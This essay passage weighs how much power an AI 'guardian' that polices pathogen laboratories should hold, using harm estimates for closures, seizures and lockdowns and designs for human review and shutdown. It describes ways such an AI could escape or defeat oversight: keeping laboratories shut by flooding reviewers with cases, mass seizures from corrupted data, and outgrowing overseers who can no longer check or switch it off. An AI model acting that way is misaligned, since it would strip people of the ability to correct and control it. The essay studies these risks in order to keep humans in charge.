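The usual argument for letting a guardian act alone is speed. Bostrom imagines a laboratory publishing a result and a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction, which could leave the authorities only hours or days to respond. He concludes that the means of control would have to exist beforehand. This is a good reason to prepare in advance, but it does not show that a machine should make the decision, because people who are on duty and already have the evidence can decide a great deal in a few hours.

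The division of work between people and machines became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both publicly supported keeping humans in charge. According to Newsweek, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told critics that it was "absurd" to suggest he favored surrendering human free will, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. A guardian AI would be governing if it confined a region, but stopping a shipment for an hour would be much like a car braking by itself to avoid a pedestrian.

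A guardian that only warns is the safest of the three arrangements if people can respond in time, but a pathogen may escape before they do. Suppose the guardian could instead order the one-day closure from the ladder, which would cause five deaths but prevent 60 percent of the loss from a release before people respond. After one positive test, closing is better than warning if a dangerous laboratory has more than a 0.8 percent chance of releasing the pathogen in that time. After two positive tests, a chance of 1 in 11,000 is enough. The case for some automatic power is therefore strong, as long as the power is mild and easy to reverse.

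When the guardian acts provisionally, it closes the laboratory and people decide what happens next. The law has to specify what happens if they do not answer. If the closure lapses, a plotter can defeat it by cutting the reviewers' communications, but if it continues, the guardian can keep any laboratory shut by sending the reviewers more cases than they can read. One solution is a closure that lapses after a day, with a single automatic extension if the reviewers cannot be reached.

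For seizures, human confirmation is harder to justify on numbers alone. After two positive tests, about one flagged laboratory in eleven is dangerous. Reviewers who released all ten harmless ones would avoid harm equal to 1,000 deaths, but releasing the dangerous one by mistake would lead to about 900,000 deaths. If the guardian's estimates are accurate, the review does more harm than good unless reviewers release fewer than one in 900 dangerous laboratories. They could come close to that only by requiring evidence that a laboratory is harmless before releasing it, such as an inspector's identification of a vaccine strain.

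The case for review is much stronger for lockdowns. After three positive tests, about one order in eleven is needless, and stopping it avoids additional harm equal to 19,900 deaths. Refusing a needed lockdown results in a net loss of 30,100 lives, because the government still seizes the laboratory. Reviewers who catch every needless order are therefore worth having if they refuse fewer than about one in fifteen of the needed ones.

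Both calculations assume the guardian's estimates are right, and the main reason for human review is that they may be wrong everywhere at once. If a training exercise got into the live data, as it did at NORAD in 1979, a guardian could seize all 100,000 laboratories within a day. That would do as much harm as ten million deaths, ten times the harm of the pandemic it was built to prevent. A fixed limit of twenty seizures would prevent most of this harm without any reviewers. But even one needless lockdown does as much harm as 20,000 deaths, so limiting the number of lockdowns is not enough, and people need to be able to refuse them.

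Reviewers are useful only if they can make up their own minds. Bostrom mentions a design in which the system sends an anonymized video of a suspicious scene to 100 randomly chosen citizens and alerts the authorities if at least ten of them think it needs investigation. Suppose a harmless scene looks suspicious to one viewer in twenty and a dangerous scene to one in five. The system would report about 3 percent of the harmless scenes and 99.8 percent of the dangerous ones. But a well-made fake would fool most of the hundred at once, so at least some reviewers need evidence that did not come through the guardian, such as a telephone call to an inspector at the site.

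Rost doubts that human oversight can survive when the AI is far more capable than the people supervising it. Legislatures can delegate power to central banks because they can follow what the banks do, judge the results and take the power back. A superintelligent guardian would understand its overseers much better than they understood it. Rost adds that courts, audits and the off switch would weaken together, since they all depend on people being able to tell when something has gone wrong.

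This objection is strongest when people cannot check the guardian's reasons, for example if it predicts from a genetic sequence alone that a new virus will spread. It is weaker when the guardian can point to evidence that people can examine, such as a freezer full of vials. A law could limit harsh powers to threats that people can verify this way. The guardian could then use only warnings and short closures in cases it cannot explain, and it would sometimes be right about a danger that people refused to believe.

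People can also judge the guardian by its results. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed in 2004 that governments wanting to use preventive force should present their evidence to other states beforehand and accept an impartial inquiry afterwards. States would face penalties for using force without good reason or for blocking a justified use of force. Penalties for wrongly blocking action matter for a guardian's reviewers too, because reviewers who are penalized only for approving false alarms will refuse too much. If they are penalized only for missed catastrophes, they will approve everything.

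Penalties may not deter a machine, so the inquiry's findings have to affect its powers instead. If the guardian gives each of a hundred laboratories a 9 percent chance of being dangerous and inspectors find a pathogen in only one, its estimates are far too high. The law could then automatically limit it to issuing warnings until its makers find the fault. The inquiry needs records that the guardian cannot alter and inspectors who do not work for its makers.

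The power to take control back also has to work in practice. Rost argues that identifiable human institutions must hold it, and that using it must not require abilities they lack. A parliament that depends on the guardian to run the power grid or detect pathogens may be unable to switch the guardian off safely. It could test this by switching the guardian off for one day each year, on a date kept secret from the guardian, and having people do its work.
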